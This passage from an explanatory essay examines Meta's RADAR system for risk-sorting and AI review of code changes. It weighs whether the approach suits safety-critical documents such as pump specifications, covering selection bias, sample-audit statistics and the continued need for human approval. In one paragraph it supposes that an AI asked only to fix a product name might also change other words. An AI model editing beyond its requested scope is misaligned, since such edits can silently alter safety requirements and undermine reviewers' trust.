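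RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Engineers later reversed the changes it reviewed one third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. These lower rates don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble.

An example from Adams and colleagues shows how much selection can matter. A risk model might flag 10 percent of changes, including 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would include the remaining 40 percent. Even if nobody reviewed either group, the incident rate among the flagged changes would be (0.6/0.1) / (0.4/0.9), or 13.5, times the rate among the rest.

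Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent without seeing a decline in safety, but the paper doesn't give separate incident and reversal rates for before and after, only overall rates. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", although a duration can't fall by more than 100 percent. They also report a more plausible 35 percent reduction in median review time.

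### What sorting by risk would require for safety documents

A document project would first need a reliable way to recognise low-risk edits. Meta updates its software constantly and can learn from the resulting incidents. A wrong alarm delay in a pump specification may cause no visible harm for years, so few manufacturers will have enough recorded failures to train a similar model.

The size of an edit is a poor substitute for this history, since a one-word change from "seconds" to "minutes" can be dangerous. A project could instead use trace links to send any edit connected to a hazard to full review. This would work only if the links were complete, because a missing link could make a dangerous edit look harmless. As with the earlier batch of forty edits, an ordinary program should do the sorting.

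The consequences of a mistake also matter. Meta releases many changes in stages and can reverse them quickly. A manufacturer can restore an earlier version of a requirement, but this won't repair pumps it has already built and delivered.

Even a good risk score wouldn't remove the duties of approval and verification described earlier, so sorting edits by risk could reduce the time people spend on simple ones but couldn't generally replace human approval. Meta's exclusion of changes that require additional reviews supports this.

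RADAR's treatment of changes made by conventional programs may be the easiest part to adapt. Meta can approve a fixed transformation once and then accept the changes it produces without an AI review of each. A document project could review a program that corrects a misspelt product name, confirm that it changes nothing else, and approve its edits as a batch. An AI's edits wouldn't qualify, even if someone had asked the AI only to correct the name, because it could also change other words.

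The project would then have to test its low-risk category by fully reviewing a random sample of the edits in it. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 changed a requirement's meaning, reviewers would need to examine about 3,000 edits and find no such change, assuming they would notice one. If they did find one, the project could return that type of edit to individual review, much as Meta blocks runbooks that have caused incidents.
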